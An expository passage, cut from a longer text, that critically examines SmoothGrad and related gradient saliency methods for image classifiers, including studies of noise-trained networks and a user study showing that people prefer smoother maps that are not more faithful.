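The function f was built as a difficult case, and theorems of this kind describe what a rich class of models permits, so the networks people train may be better behaved. If the slope of f were known to change by at most 5 per unit of x, for example, the slope at the origin could differ from the mean slope at σ = 0.2 by at most 0.8, and a mean of 1.55 would guarantee that it is positive. The slope of this f changes by as much as 32 per unit. Such limits are rarely known for real networks, and for ReLU networks, as noted above, they don't exist.

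### Networks trained on noise

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025) report in *Sampling Matters in Explanations* that SmoothGrad can fail on networks trained with noise. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 5,000 batches of eight images, adding Gaussian noise with σ between 0.1 and 0.3 and varying the brightness. The maps looked worse afterwards. They attribute this to the network having learned to ignore the noise, so that noisy copies no longer produced informative gradients.

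The evidence is a set of example pictures without a faithfulness score. Noise and brightness changed together, so the pictures don't show which of them mattered. Some evidence also points the other way. Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained with Gaussian noise and found a negligible effect on the fine grain of the gradient maps, although they left out the detailed results. The two findings may be compatible, since a map can look worse without becoming grainier.

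But suppose Luo and colleagues are right and the network does learn to ignore the noise. Its output on the noisy copies is then close to its output on the original, so f_σ(x) is close to f(x). The smoothed model now resembles the network more closely, at least in its output at this input, even though the picture is less appealing.

The variance bound from an earlier section suggests why. The length of m is at most the standard deviation of the output under the noise, divided by σ. If fine-tuning reduces that standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, this bound falls from 5 to 0.5 at σ = 0.2. People usually rescale a map before displaying it, which hides the drop in its size. The sampling error need not shrink in the same proportion, so it may take up more of the picture. A faint, untidy map could accurately show that small independent changes to the pixels hardly affect this network's output.

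Luo and colleagues recommend dropping pixels at random instead of adding noise, and show that this scores higher than SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on the mutual information between the image and the map, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. By that measure, a copy of the image would be the best possible explanation of any network, so a high score is not evidence of faithfulness. They also conclude from their theory that the ideal samples come from the distribution of natural images. Taken literally, this would mean averaging the gradient over the same photographs for every input, so every image of a class would get the same map.

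### What 65 people preferred

People do like smoother maps. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students, all with at least a year's experience in computer vision, gradient maps for ten Fashion-MNIST images and ten CIFAR-10 images. The maps came from the three kinds of network in the ROAD comparison above, and the students didn't know which network had produced which map. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

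| | Normal training | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The study compared plain gradients of different networks, not SmoothGrad maps, so it is evidence about what people like in a map and only indirectly about averaging over noise.

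The students put the least trust in the most accurate networks. The other two resist attacks much better, though. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy on images altered to mislead them was about 54 percent, against 4.8 percent for the normal network, so someone worried about attacks would have good reason to prefer them. But the students could not see this resistance in a map of one image.

The ratings also did not follow the faithfulness scores. On Fashion-MNIST the ROAD score was 0.22 for normal training and 0.23 for the blurred version, and on CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.20 to 0.24. Across the two datasets combined, the rating for sufficient information rose by 1.25 points on a five-point scale. The students seem to have been judging how well the maps matched the object, since their comments described the normal network's maps as highlighting irrelevant pixels and praised the blurred version's for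 a better match.

Someone who sees only the image and the map, not the network, can only check whether the highlights fall where a person would look. Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad in much the same way. If a network recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water, and raters will probably call it noisy or wrong. They would prefer an outline of the boat from a program that never used the network. A study of faithfulness would have to ask people questions whose answers can be checked against the network, such as what it will predict when the water is removed, and count how often they are right.
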